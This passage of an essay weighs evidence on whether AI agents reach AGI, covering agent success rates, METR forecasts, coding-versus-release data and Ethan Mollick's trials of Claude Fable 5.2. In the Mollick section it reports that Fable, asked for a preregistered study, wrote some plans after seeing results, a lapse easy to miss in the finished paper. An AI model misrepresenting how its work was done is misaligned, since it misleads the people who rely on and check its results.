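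In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a critique of forecasts of very rapid AI progress, Naam draws a pessimistic conclusion from the two companies' figures. By his reading, Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's do so on tasks of about 16 minutes. He raised the OpenAI figure above the company's own to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

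Naam compares these times with forecasts based on METR's benchmark, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The forecast task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the discrepancy arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Even after a full tenfold adjustment, the forecasts would be three or four times too high.

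Employees also choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate will understate what the agents can do if employees give them only the hardest problems, and overstate it if employees give them only tasks they expect an agent to manage. As models improve, employees may also hand over harder tasks, which could keep the success rate flat.

Agents can speed up research even if they often fail, because researchers can discard the failures. Naam reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's measure of model capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to greater spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic made METR redact what Naam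 calls the most compelling evidence.

### More code and slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match. MIT Sloan described the study in September 2026.

These results could occur even if the code were perfect. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the effort behind a release, and that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast. The other 64%, which might include deciding what to build, reviewing changes and talking to users, takes as long as before. Releases would then rise by 30%. The same figures could also mean that developers use AI to produce a lot of code that they later rewrite or abandon.

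Either way, a grader who compared code samples would overestimate the effect on finished software. The first explanation helps the case for AGI only a little, because anyone who claims a system can do most economically valuable work also has to explain why it isn't doing the other 64%, which could be because people haven't allowed it to or because it can't.

Figures from the freelance market are just as ambiguous. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. Clients were evidently still paying people for a great deal of work involving AI, but this could reflect new demand as easily as the limits of the technology.

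### Ethan Mollick's trials

Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who criticised GDPval-AA, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release and described the results on his blog, One Useful Thing, in November 2026. He defined AGI as an AI that can match most experts in most kinds of intellectual work done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, but he still judged that the model only "almost" met it.

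He set Fable a varied series of tasks:

- **Hardware:** Fable turned a small keyboard into a games console with six games. Mollick knew of no public instructions, so it worked out the controls from the code of two existing apps. It succeeded on the first attempt.
- **Business:** Mollick asked for a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take him 20 minutes a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects are coming up. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues.
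- **Teaching:** Fable recreated a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, covering 35 major works. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second childish, and Fable noticed neither problem.
- **Research:** Fable wrote a paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. The paper ran to 182 pages because Fable added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything.

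Mollick teaches entrepreneurship, so he is well qualified to grade the business plan and the paper. He would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, and on a first read he rated the paper above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But he stopped the business before it started, partly because he feared customers would pay and not get something good in return. His grade for the business therefore covers only the plan, and nobody knows whether Fable could have run the company. Fable's own estimate of the chance of success was 20–40%.

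The paper has a similar gap. Mollick had asked for a preregistered study, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, but Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. Anyone who graded only the finished paper could easily miss this. No human has fully checked the results.

These trials are one person's case report. He chose the tasks, knew that an AI had done the work, and had no human attempts at the same tasks for comparison. He also gave feedback on some tasks, so those results show what Fable could do with an experienced supervisor. The trials are valuable for details that few benchmarks would reveal, such as that a system can do months of scholarship accurately without noticing that the result is dull.

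### Missing ability or a bad workplace

People who think current systems are AGI can reply that weak results at work reflect slow adoption, poor tools or bad management. A new employee without a password or access to the client's files would also achieve little, but that wouldn't show that she lacked general intelligence.

There is good evidence that tools matter. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks in the Codex harness and 20.5% in OpenClaw. But Sun and colleagues found that, in general, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice among well-built harnesses. Slow adoption can't explain the scores on Agents' Last Exam or RLI, where the agent receives the task and starts work. It is also an unlikely explanation at OpenAI and Google, whose staff have early access to the best models and strong reasons to use them.

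Management is harder to rule out. An employee who has worked on a project for a year may leave out half of what an agent needs to know, and Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests is only an estimate. A company could investigate this with an experiment on ordinary work:

1. Draw tasks at random from everything a department has to do, so that employees can't choose which ones the agent gets.
2. Give each task to an agent and to a skilled contractor who has never worked there, with the same instructions, files and software.
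3. Let both ask questions, and record how much help each one needs.
4. Follow the work until someone uses it, and count errors that appear later.

If the contractor failed as often as the agent, the instructions or the workplace would probably be at fault. If she succeeded where the agent failed, the agent would lack something she had, and her questions might show what it was. Neither OpenAI's success rates nor the figures on software releases include such a comparison.

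Companies could test how adoption affects results by keeping the same model for a year after newer ones come out. If its success rate on comparable tasks rose as staff reorganised their work around it, the early results understated what the model could do. If the rate stayed flat and then jumped when the company installed a newer model, the old model's limits were the more likely cause of its failures.
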